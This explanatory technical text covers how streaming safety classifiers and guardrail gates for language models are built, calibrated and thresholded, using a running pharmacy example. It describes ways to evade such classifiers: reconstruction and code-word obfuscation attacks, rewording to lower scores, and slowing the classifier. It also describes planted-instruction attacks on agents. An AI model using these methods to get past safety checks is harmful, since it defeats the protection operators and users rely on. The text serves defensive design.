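NVIDIA and AWS have chosen opposite defaults for whether users see text before it is checked. NVIDIA's manual page *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* says that its NeMo Guardrails toolkit shows text first by default and checks it in chunks of 200 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, that is four seconds of unchecked text. If the check then fails, the stream ends with an error message, and NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* leaves the customer's software to handle the text already shown. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* holds text back by default and offers immediate display as an option, but AWS can't mask sensitive data with that option. The pharmacy's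 gate has to hold text back because it sends flagged replies for rewriting, which must happen before Anna reads them.

Smaller chunks shorten the delay but give the classifier less context. NVIDIA recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context and warns that chunks of 128 may miss violations that span two chunks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) has a default interval of 50 characters, or roughly a dozen tokens of English. NeMo Guardrails repeats the last 50 tokens of each chunk at the start of the next check, so with 200-token chunks the second check covers tokens 151 to 400. That overlap fails if the reply names Daniel at token 140 and mentions "his insulin" at token 210, because neither check includes both his name and the reference to his illness.

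*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) instead divides the stream at sentence ends. The classifier checks the first sentence while the model writes the second into a hidden buffer. Each later check covers the customer's question and everything written so far. Across five test sets, the classifier flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences.

Frequent checks also give the classifier more chances to wrongly flag a harmless reply. Suppose each check wrongly flags 2% of compliant text. If the errors were independent, a gate that checks each reply eight times would cut off 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, of compliant replies. Checks on the same reply tend to err together, so the true figure would be between 2% and 15%. Yu and colleagues count a false alarm at any point in a reply as an error, and by that measure their classifier wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe replies on average and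 15.2% on the worst test set.

Some methods train classifiers to judge unfinished replies. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) uses 29,000 prompt-reply pairs with labels on individual tokens, so that the classifier learns from incomplete sentences. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to forecast how harmful the rest of a reply is likely to be. For each unfinished reply in the training data, four models write four continuations each, another model scores all 16 for harm, and the classifier learns to predict the average score. In their tests, a reply counts as unsafe only after two consecutive unsafe predictions, so a single stray score doesn't stop it.

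The forecasting classifier flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe replies by the end of the sentence where the harm began, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. A comparable classifier trained to find the point where text becomes unsafe missed 7.9%. Calling the 92.6% "on time" is generous, since a gate that shows text immediately would already have displayed most of that sentence.

A gate that acts on a forecast also cuts off some replies that would never have broken the rule. "Daniel Lind's" reveals nothing about his health, but most ways of continuing it would, so a forecast could stop Anna's reply before the word "insulin". The model might instead have written "Daniel Lind's order is something I can't discuss", which complies. Acting on the forecast therefore stops some violations sooner but reduces transparency, as the definitions of enforcement use the term.

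### Why Anthropic merged its input and output classifiers

The most detailed public account of a gate's position and compute use concerns the classifiers Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the earlier design, one classifier read the prompt and a smaller one read the reply as the model wrote it. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes two kinds of attack that got past this pair.

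In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a forbidden question across a harmless-looking text, such as a file of computer code, and asks the model to assemble the question and answer it, so the input classifier finds only fragments. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model replace revealing words with harmless ones, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so the output classifier reads about flavorings. A pharmacy customer could do the same by asking the assistant to call insulin "apples". The reply "Daniel's apples arrive on Thursday" looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't also read the request.

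These disguises make the model's answers worse. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less, so Anthropic could not rely on this effect for protection.

Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It assesses the prompt alone, then assesses each batch of reply tokens together with the prompt. The system stores its intermediate results for the prompt, so it doesn't reprocess the prompt for every batch. Anthropic used its existing type of input classifier for this without special training. Human testers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as with the pair, but classification needed 50% more computing because the larger model now also had to process every reply.

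### A probe that reads the model's activations

To bring the cost down, Anthropic took advantage of work that the main model does anyway. As Claude processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The final system's first check is a linear probe, which takes the activations from all layers at token *t*, written ψₜ, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds everything up:

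*z*ₜ = *W*ᵀψₜ + *b*

Here *W* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *z*ₜ is the probe's score as a logit. A score of zero corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and higher scores correspond to higher probabilities. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an example of the computation required, using Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the separate 4-billion-parameter version as a classifier needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

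The score for a single token is unreliable, so the system smooths it. In training, the probe averages its scores over the last 16 tokens. In use, the system keeps an exponential moving average instead, which needs only one stored number *a* from one token to the next:

*a*ₜ = β*a*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)*z*ₜ

The constant β sets how slowly the average changes. For example, if β = 0.9 and the average is −4, which is clearly harmless, one stray token with a score of 6 raises the average only to −3. It takes five such tokens in a row to push it above zero. The average alone is therefore enough to distinguish a brief spike from a run of suspicious tokens.

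Training the probe is also difficult because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Two replies may begin with the same harmless words before one turns harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe toward 50% on the shared beginning. Anthropic therefore gives each position in the text a weight proportional to *e* raised to the power of its smoothed score. Positions that the probe already scores as harmless count for little, while confident false alarms count heavily.

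Only operators with access to the model's activations can use a probe. The pharmacy rents its model, so it would have to use a small external classifier instead. A probe must also be fitted to a particular model, so an operator who replaces the model has to train a new probe.

### The cascade as three states

The probe monitors every exchange. When its smoothed score rises above a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two scores:

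*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the final threshold is zero. A probe score of 1.5 (82% as a probability) and a classifier score of −3 (5%) give 0.825 − 1.35 = −0.525, so the reply continues. With a probe score of 4 and the same classifier score, the result is 0.85, so the system stops the reply. A low score from the external classifier can therefore outweigh a mildly suspicious probe score but not a very high one. Combining the two makes sense because they make different mistakes. On attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

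*Constitutional Classifiers++* contains no state machine, but its description fits one with three states:

| Current state | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Probe average at or below its threshold | Continue the reply; stay in Screening |
| Screening | Probe average above its threshold | Run the external classifier; go to Escalated |
| Escalated | Combined score at or below the final threshold | Continue the reply; return to Screening |
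| Escalated | Combined score above the final threshold | Stop the reply; go to Flagged |
| Flagged | Any further text | Withhold it; stay in Flagged |

The return from Escalated to Screening is an assumption, since the paper does not specify what happens after the second check clears an exchange. It also doesn't specify whether the reply pauses during that check. If the reply continues during a 0.2-second check, a model writing 50 tokens per second adds ten tokens before the verdict. The machine also stores the moving average, which the table leaves out, so in Ray's terms it has three control states and one register.

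The table also shows the main weakness of any cascade. The better classifier can't catch violations that never leave Screening. If the first stage fails to escalate 2% of violations and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the cascade misses 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10, or 11.8%, which is worse than the second stage alone. False blocks are rarer, because both stages have to err. If the first stage escalates 10% of compliant exchanges and the second wrongly flags 2% of those, the false-block rate is 0.2%. Builders can therefore set a low first threshold, which escalates more traffic but misses fewer violations.

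### What the cascade costs

An earlier Anthropic cascade had no probe. Its first stage was a small external classifier that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage, read all traffic and sent about 10% of it on. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 0.333 of that, or 77%, which matches the share *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports. In such a design, escalating less traffic saves little compute, and reducing the compute used by the first stage saves more.

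| System | Computing for classifiers (earlier pair = 100) | Traffic reaching the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | No second stage |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | No second stage |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8 | About 10% |
| Probe followed by external classifier | 3.5 | About 5.5% |

The cascade of two external classifiers used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of this saving came from the two-stage design. A newer model and more efficient software had already cut the second-stage classifier's compute to a third. Multiplying that factor of 3 by the cascade's 2.3 gives almost 7, not the reported 5.4. Rounding could explain much of the gap. If the first stage used 0.4 times as much compute as the second and escalated 12% of its inputs, it would still account for 77% of the total, but the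 combined saving would be a factor of 5.8.

With the probe, the first stage uses almost no compute, so the second stage accounts for nearly all that remains. On the table's scale, the updated second-stage classifier would use about 50 if it read everything. It reads 5.5% of traffic, which brings its compute to 2.75, most of the reported 3.5. At 3.5, the final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that this adds roughly 1% to the total compute of running a model.

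The traffic figures come from a month-long trial on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The trial was a shadow deployment, meaning that the system ran alongside the live service without affecting replies. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 550 and the system flagged five (0.05%). Stopping every exchange the probe escalated would have affected about 110 times as many users as stopping only the flagged ones.

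### Ordering several different checks

Anthropic's cascade runs the same check twice, with more computing the second time. An ordinary business usually needs several different checks, such as whether a request is on topic, whether a reply contains personal data, and whether the company's records support it. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets a developer arrange separate checks, called rails, around a model. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* lists five kinds: input rails for the user's message, retrieval rails for documents returned by a search, dialog rails for the course of the conversation, execution rails for tool calls, and output rails for the reply.

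Retrieval rails suit the pharmacy particularly well. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a retrieval rail can reject or change a retrieved passage before the model receives it. The pharmacy could use one to apply its rule about the verified customer's records even when the search returns both Linds' records.

Whether rails run in sequence or in parallel affects both speed and correctness. If three rails take 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds, running them one after another takes 450 milliseconds, while running them in parallel takes 200. Running them in parallel is safe only if none of them changes the text. If one rail masks names while another searches the text for names, the result depends on which finishes first. NVIDIA warns of such race conditions and recommends sequential execution for rails that alter the input.

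NeMo Guardrails can also start the model before the input check has finished, which NVIDIA calls speculative generation. If 2% of requests are unsafe, the other 98% no longer have to wait for the check, but the operator pays for some replies that the system then discards. The output rails still check every reply before it goes out. This option doesn't work with streaming. It would also be risky if the model could make tool calls before the check finished, because the system can't always undo an action such as a refill order.

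Zhou and colleagues argue that a toolkit of this kind leaves its users without guidance on how the checks should depend on one another. Their own system, SafeShield, assigns each request up to four decisions: whether to admit it, how to handle it, whether the retrieved evidence is good enough, and whether to release the reply. It logs every decision with its reason, including decisions to let something pass. They compared it with NeMo Guardrails on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, using the same small model, Qwen3-4B, in both:

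| System | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 69.0% | 98.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 52.0% | 100.0% |
| SafeShield | 88.0% | 89.5% |

The comparison is weak evidence about NeMo Guardrails in general. The version that Zhou and colleagues set up blocked fewer harmful prompts than the model did without any guardrail, so the result probably reflects that configuration. A developer could get a different result by adding a dedicated safety classifier to NeMo Guardrails. SafeShield's lead also depends on the even split between harmful and harmless prompts. Only 100 of the pharmacy's 10,000 conversations involve a violation, so blocking 10.5% of the harmless ones would turn away about 1,040 customers.

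In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues kept the classifiers the same and changed only the gate. In one version, a rejection at the prompt check ended the request. In the other, the system logged the rejection but continued processing the request. The share of harmful requests stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%, because later stages caught only some of the harmful requests that the prompt check had rejected. The share of harmless requests refused barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.5%.

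## Setting the thresholds that turn scores into verdicts

The pharmacy's gate flags a reply when its score reaches 0.5, but 0.5 isn't necessarily the best threshold. A lower threshold would catch more leaks but also block more harmless replies. The best choice depends on how rare leaks are and how much harm is done by missing a leak or blocking a harmless reply.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose the pharmacy's staff take the same 10,000 replies, 100 of them leaks, and work out what other thresholds would have done:

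| Threshold | Leaks passed | Miss rate *m* | Harmless replies flagged | False-block rate *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 4% | 594 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10% | 198 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 30% | 20 | 0.2% |

Plotting *f* against *m* for every possible threshold gives the classifier's trade-off curve, or ROC curve. Changing the threshold only moves the gate along this curve.

A more elaborate rule can't get below the curve either. Scores between 0.5 and 0.8 include 20% of the leaks and 1.8% of the harmless replies, so they are about 11 times as common among leaks as among harmless replies. Scores between 0.3 and 0.5 include 6% of the leaks and 4% of the harmless replies, so this likelihood ratio is only 1.5. If a gate released some leaks from the upper band, it would have to catch the same number in the lower band to keep its miss rate at 10%, and it would block over seven times as many harmless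 replies for each leak caught there. The best rule therefore blocks the scores with the highest likelihood ratios first and stops when the miss rate is acceptable.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved this in 1933, and Theorem 2 in Ray's paper applies it to gates. The theorem covers any wrapper that uses the same information, whether it smooths the score, tosses a coin or feeds the score through a state machine. A coin toss can give values of *m* and *f* between those of two thresholds. For example, blocking half of the lower band at random gives *m* = 7% and *f* = 4%. A single threshold is the best rule only if higher scores always correspond to higher likelihood ratios. If the classifier gave 0.6 to every reply that named a drug, and most of those replies were harmless, the pharmacy might do better to allow that band and block the one below it.

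New information can lower the curve if the classifier can use it. Ray presented each of 123 tool calls in two versions, one where the instruction behind the call came from the user and one where it came from an untrusted document. A classifier that reads only the call can't tell the versions apart. When the prompt also included the instruction's source, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorized version higher about 97% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 56% for a 3-billion-parameter model and stayed at 50% for one with half a billion parameters.

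A gate that stores earlier scores can also block fewer compliant proposals at the same level of risk. Ray's smallest example has two steps. The first proposal gets a high or a low score, and if the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets the same low score. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time after a blocked high score, but only 2% of the time after a blocked low score. With the risk of any violation held at 5%, a gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for a gate that doesn't store it and 1.14 for one that uses a single fixed threshold.

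### When violations are rare

Suppose a gate handles one million replies, of which 100 violate the policy, and its classifier has *m* = 5% and *f* = 0.1%. The gate stops 95 violations. It also stops 0.1% of the 999,900 compliant replies, or about 1,000. Only 95 of some 1,095 blocks, or 8.7%, are correct. If π is the share of replies that violate the policy, the share of correct blocks is:

π(1 − *m*) / [π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*]

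Here π is 0.0001. For half the blocks to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about one in 10,500. On a test set in which half the items are violations, 99.9% of the same classifier's blocks would be correct, so an operator can't use benchmark accuracy to tell how many live blocks are correct.

The same correction applies to a score presented as a probability. If a classifier's score of 0.9 is accurate on data that is half violations, the odds of a violation are 9 to 1. In traffic with one violation per 10,000 replies, those odds become 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

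It can still make sense to block such a reply. If a miss does harm λ, a false block does harm *w*, and *p* is the true probability of a violation, blocking does less harm on average when λ*p* exceeds *w*(1 − *p*), which means when *p* exceeds *w*/(*w* + λ). A pharmacy that considers a leak 1,000 times as bad as a lost reply should block whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. For that pharmacy, the gate that was wrong in 91% of its blocks did well, because it lost 1,000 replies but prevented harm equal to losing 95,000. An operator who thinks a leak is only five times as bad as a lost reply would be better off without the gate.

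### Two thresholds and an uncertain band

The pharmacy could use two cut-offs instead of one. Replies scoring below 0.3 are "safe", those at 0.8 or above are "violating", and the rest are "uncertain". By the table above, the gate would block 70 leaks and 20 harmless replies and let 4 leaks through. The uncertain band would hold 26 leaks and 574 harmless replies. If a pharmacist read those 600 and judged all of them correctly, the result would be *m* = 4% and *f* = 0.2%, which no single threshold achieves. The improvement comes entirely from the pharmacist's knowledge. By Theorem 2, sending the uncertain replies to another rule based on the same score gains nothing.

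Some guard models output a middle verdict themselves. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes three labels, "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial". The third is for text whose harmfulness depends on the application. To create it, the Qwen team trained two models on differently balanced data, so that one leaned toward "unsafe" and the other toward "safe", and labeled text "controversial" when the two disagreed. The label therefore marks text near the decision boundary, and nobody had to decide which applications could accept that text.

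An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The effect shows in the F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. These are the results of the 8-billion-parameter version on prompts:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
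| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Mean of all seven sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The Qwen team calculated its headline average of 90.0 using the better mode for each test set. An operator who must use one mode for all traffic gets about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing model with only two labels.

Cloud filters grade by severity instead. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety rates text from 0 to 7 by how serious the consequences of showing it would be, and can reduce the scale to 0, 2, 4 and 6. For its Foundry platform, Microsoft names the levels safe, low, medium and high and applies them to hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The operator chooses the level at which filtering starts, which by default is medium for text models and low for image models. The names are easy to misread because "low" is the strictest setting, flagging everything from low severity upward.

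A threshold on severity can't replace one on probability, or vice versa, because an output can be high on one scale and low on the other. "Daniel's order is here" certainly reveals something, but very little. "Daniel's usual Thursday injection" may or may not refer to insulin, but if it does, it reveals a great deal.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing guard models can adapt to a change in strictness. Its 4,000 test items fall into five tiers of severity. The strict policy allows only the lowest tier, and the loose policy allows the lowest three. Even with a new threshold fitted for each policy, Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts fell by 19.2% from the strict policy to the loose one. Part of the drop occurs because violations make up half the items under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. That difference alone would lower the F1 score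 of a classifier with *m* = *f* = 10% from 0.90 to 0.82. The rest of the drop suggests that a model trained on two labels learns to estimate the probability that text is unsafe, which is a poor guide to how severe the text is.

Ding and colleagues trained a model to score severity from 0 to 100, with default thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. A pharmacy that wanted to relax its rule could raise one number instead of retraining a classifier. But severity is hard to label consistently. The language model that drafted labels for the test set agreed with the human annotators on only 70% of prompts and 63% of responses.

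### Many chances to leak

A miss rate describes one reply, but a persistent user gets many. Suppose someone makes *H* requests that each lead the model to draft a leak, and the classifier misses each draft independently with probability *m*. The chance that at least one leak gets through is:

1 − (1 − *m*)^*H*

For *m* = 5% and *H* = 20, this is 64%. If only a share *q* of the drafts are violations, *qm* replaces *m*. With *q* = 1%, the risk over 20 replies is about 1%. The 64% risk therefore applies to attackers and to models that keep making the same mistake, while ordinary customers face a much smaller risk.

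The formula also assumes independent errors. A user who repeats one sentence word for word will probably get the same verdict each time, which keeps the risk near 5%, while rephrasing brings it closer to 64%. Whether or not errors are independent, the risk can't exceed *H* × *m*, so holding *m* to 0.25% is enough to keep the risk over 20 violating drafts to 5%.

Limiting *H* is often easier than improving *m*. If the gate closes the conversation after the third flag, an attacker whose every request produces a leaking draft succeeds only if the classifier misses at least one of the first three drafts. That chance is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The reduction comes entirely from a counter in the gate, with no change to the classifier.

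### Calibrating a threshold on known violations

A miss rate measured on a few dozen examples could be luck. Conformal calibration chooses a threshold with a guarantee that holds for any classifier and any distribution of scores. Ray's version works as follows:

1. Collect *n* replies that are known to break the rule, and score each one.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by the target miss rate τ and round down to a whole number *k*.
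4. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, and block every reply that scores at or above it. If *k* is 0, block everything.

Suppose the pharmacy has 39 known leaks and a target of 5%. Then *k* is 40 × 0.05 = 2, and the threshold is the second-lowest score. If the lowest scores are 0.12, 0.31 and 0.38, the gate blocks any output that scores 0.31 or higher.

The guarantee assumes that the next leak resembles the 39 collected ones, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places when all 40 scores are ranked. The gate misses the leak only if its score is below the second-lowest of the 39, which puts it in one of the two lowest places. The chance of that is at most 2/40, or 5%.

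The same reasoning sets a minimum number of examples. With 19 leaks, *k* is 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the lowest score becomes the threshold. With 18, *k* is 0.95 rounded down to 0, so the only threshold with a 5% certificate is the one that blocks everything. Twenty violating steps require a target of 0.25%, which needs 399 examples because 400 × 0.0025 = 1. If one reply in 10,000 is a leak, staff would have to search about four million replies to find 399 leaks.

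Treating a whole conversation as one example avoids dividing the target by *H*. The procedure then uses the lowest-scoring violation in each conversation and needs at least 19 conversations for a 5% target. But entire conversations have to resemble those the gate will process, including in length.

The certificate's 5% miss rate is only an average over all the calibration sets the pharmacy might have collected, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. With 19 examples, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. The procedure doesn't use harmless replies, so it doesn't limit false blocks. It also requires future leaks to resemble the collected ones, which fails if staff invented the examples or if attackers disguise their requests to get low scores.

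### A test of 23 classifiers

Ray applied the procedure to 23 models, including dedicated guard models and general language models asked for a risk score from 0 to 100. The 132 items, 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals, came from AgentDojo, a public test of whether agents obey instructions planted in the material they read. Ray repeatedly split the items in half, calibrating on one and testing on the other.

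At a 5% target, all 23 models had to block everything. Half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18, fewer than the required 19, so even a nearly perfect classifier would have failed. At 10%, Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of ordinary tasks. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, with a margin of error that reached 26.4%. Across all 23 models and four targets, the margin of error stayed within the target in 26 of 92 cases.

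The 78% partly results from the small sample. With 17 or 18 violations and a 10% target, *k* is 1, so the lowest-scoring violation sets the threshold. Without ties, that should give a miss rate of about 5%. The observed rate was 1%, probably because several violations shared the lowest score, which would make the gate stricter than intended.

The items were also hard to judge because each instruction appeared without the document it came from, and some attackers' goals are harmful only if the user didn't ask for them. On a set of 60 actions that Ray wrote with the relevant details included, a 7-billion-parameter model with a 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and falsely blocked 3%. The test without source documents is good evidence that small calibration sets hurt performance, but weak evidence that current classifiers are inadequate.

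An operator also can't rely on the usual summary, the area under the trade-off curve (AUC), to compare classifiers. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant item. Three models in Ray's test had nearly the same AUC, about 0.81, but their curves differed visibly at low false-block rates, where most products have to operate. A requirement such as "at most 10% false blocks at 5% misses" lets the operator compare classifiers at the error rates the product needs.

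Even the full curve is measured only on fixed texts, so it doesn't show how an agent reacts to being blocked. Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with planted instructions. A gate using a 3-billion-parameter classifier cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, five attacks succeeded only when the gate was on, because a blocked call had led the agent to act differently.

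### Certifying a stream of claims

While Ray's procedure certifies a single decision to block or allow, *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a process that rewrites replies as the model produces them. The method divides the text into claims, usually sentences, at points where a period or line break is likely and the claim has reached a minimum length. A guard model scores the text after each claim. If the score for "safe" doesn't exceed the score for every unsafe category by a set margin, the system deletes the claim and has the model write another. If the model gets stuck, the system randomly alters the model's stored intermediate results to produce more varied text.

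To certify a given setting, the operator runs it on *N* sample prompts and measures the average risk *a*. The true average risk is then at most *b*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where *b* is the value above *a* that solves:

*a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)) = ln(1/δ)/*N*

The method also calculates a limit with a second formula and uses the lower of the two. If the measured risk is 5% and δ is 5%, the method certifies a risk of at most about 12% with 100 prompts and about 7% with 1,000. The true risk exceeds this limit for at most a fraction δ of possible samples, a guarantee that Ray's average lacks. To certify several settings at once, Kang and colleagues test each one and divide δ among the tests.

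Tests of the method used two Llama 3.1 models and harmful requests with added text designed to defeat the models' training. Every setting certified for a risk of at most 0.10 stayed below that limit. A reply took about 7 seconds, or less than 5 when the guard model reused earlier computation. Writing ten complete replies and picking the safest took over 40 seconds and resulted in a higher risk.

The certificate has a serious gap because it measures risk by the guard model's own score. If the guard gives "Daniel's apples arrive on Thursday" a low risk score, the sentence adds almost nothing to the certified risk, even if it is harmful. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the guard.

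Rewriting until the guard passes a draft can release more real leaks than blocking at the first flag. Suppose half the model's drafts of a claim are leaks, with the pharmacy's *m* = 10% and *f* = 2%. A gate that blocks at the first flag releases a leak 5% of the time. A gate that keeps redrafting releases one in 0.05/(0.05 + 0.49), or 9.3%, of cases. If every draft is a leak, the redrafting gate is certain to release one eventually. A limit on retries, like the single rewrite in the pharmacy's table, prevents this.

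Kang and colleagues' method doesn't in general produce the same mix of replies as drawing whole replies until the guard accepts one, though they state that it does, apart from the random disturbances. Suppose a model begins with sentence A or B equally often and continues safely every time after A but only one time in ten after B. Drawing whole replies yields A ten times as often as B, while redrafting only the latest claim, as the method does, yields them equally often. The method therefore keeps more of the openings that tend to lead to unsafe text.

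### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has publicly described one threshold choice. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic sorts computer security requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits. They should allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group, low-risk work such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, falls between these. Anthropic expects to allow many requests in this group but still blocks a large fraction of them.

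Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the range of harmless requests that get blocked a safety margin and says it is much larger than in any earlier launch. In the terms used here, Anthropic set a low threshold because it considers a miss far worse than a false block. The margin also gives some protection against disguised harmful requests. If a harmful request scores 0.9 and rewording lowers that to 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 lets it through but a threshold of 0.2 still blocks it. Anthropic has not published the thresholds or the miss and false-block rates, so outsiders can't check whether the margin is the right size.

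Users whose requests are flagged get a response from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that an immunologist triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. At launch, even "What is protein?" led to a switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that false positives might increase while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats. Anthropic has since changed the margin in both directions, with more flags in routine coding and fewer on benign biology questions.

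How much the safeguards reduce performance depends heavily on the task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they cut Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of agent tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that they diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The overall loss on this test was small because the safeguards diverted few tasks and Opus 4.8 could still complete some of them.

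## Deciding what follows a flag

The harm from a false flag depends on what the gate does next. If the pharmacy's classifier wrongly flags a message about Anna's tablets, she loses the whole answer under one design but only a sentence under another. The choice of design also affects how many real leaks get through.

### The pharmacy gate's full table

The pharmacy's three-state table followed a whole conversation and allowed one rewrite. The full table follows a single reply, from the customer's message until the gate sends or refuses something, and allows two rewrites. Besides the classifier's three verdicts, it has two new events: a timeout, when the model or the classifier exceeds its time limit, and "text ready", when the model has finished a draft or a rewrite. A dash means that the gate ignores the event.

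| State | Text ready | Safe | Uncertain | Violating | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | Go to Checking | – | – | – | Go to Refused |
| Checking, fewer than two rewrites so far | – | Send; go to Sent | Go to Rewriting | Go to Rewriting | Go to Refused |
| Checking, two rewrites so far | – | Send; go to Sent | Go to Refused; pass the draft to a pharmacist | Go to Refused | Go to Refused |
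| Rewriting | Add one to the count; go to Checking | – | – | – | Go to Refused |
| Sent | – | – | – | – | – |
| Refused | – | – | – | – | – |

When the gate enters Refused, it sends a fixed message. It can enter Sent only after a "safe" verdict in Checking, so Anna receives text from the model only in the exact form the classifier passed. Rewrites return to Checking because they can break the rule again, as "the other Lind order, insulin" did. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a similar safeguard. According to Anthropic, it can deny a command that another program changed after the classifier reviewed it.

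An uncertain draft also goes to Rewriting, although most uncertain drafts are harmless (574 of 600 in the pharmacy's sample). Anna waits a little longer for a rewrite, but a refusal would leave her without an answer. The two verdicts lead to different results only after the second rewrite. If the draft is still uncertain at that point, the gate sends it to a pharmacist, who can look at the records and reply later.

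A timeout leads to Refused, so the gate fails closed. If the classifier fails to respond to 50 of 10,000 replies, and one reply in a hundred contains a leak, failing open would release half a leak on average and spare about 50 customers a refusal. If a leak is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, failing open does ten times as much harm as failing closed. Failing open would also let people bypass the check by slowing the classifier down, for instance with very long messages. The gate doesn't try a rewrite after a timeout, because the new version would go to the same unresponsive classifier. Claude Code also fails closed, denying an action when the server's check returns no verdict.

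The cells with dashes matter when messages arrive late. If the classifier returns "safe" a second after the timeout, the gate is already in Refused and ignores it. Each verdict must also include the number of the draft it refers to, or a delayed verdict on the first draft could release the second.

With the rewrite count limited to two, the machine has eight states when written out in full, because Checking needs three copies and Rewriting needs two. The conversation's state can set the starting count. If the conversation is already in Watched, the gate starts the count at two, so it never rewrites a flagged draft. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate a computer, also allows at most two retries from the same screen, and its guard returns the reason for each block.

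### Redaction, refusal and human review

Guardrails AI, a toolkit for checking model outputs, lets a developer choose what happens when a check fails. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* defines eight responses:

| Action | Effect | Result for Anna's draft |
|---|---|---|
| `NOOP` | Log the failure and release the text | She reads about Daniel's insulin |
| `EXCEPTION` | Raise an error | The pharmacy's own program has to handle it |
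| `REFRAIN` | Return nothing | She gets no reply |
| `FILTER` | Drop the failing field from structured data | If each order has its own field, she sees only hers |
| `FIX` | Apply a programmed correction | The sentence about Daniel disappears |
| `REASK` | Ask the model again and supply the reason | The model writes a new draft |
| `FIX_REASK` | Correct, check again, and ask the model if the check fails | The model writes a new draft only if the deletion wasn't enough |
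| `CUSTOM` | Run the developer's own function | The draft could go to a pharmacist |

With `NOOP`, the gate only monitors content. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls the equivalent setting "detect" and recommends it for testing a guardrail before it affects customers.

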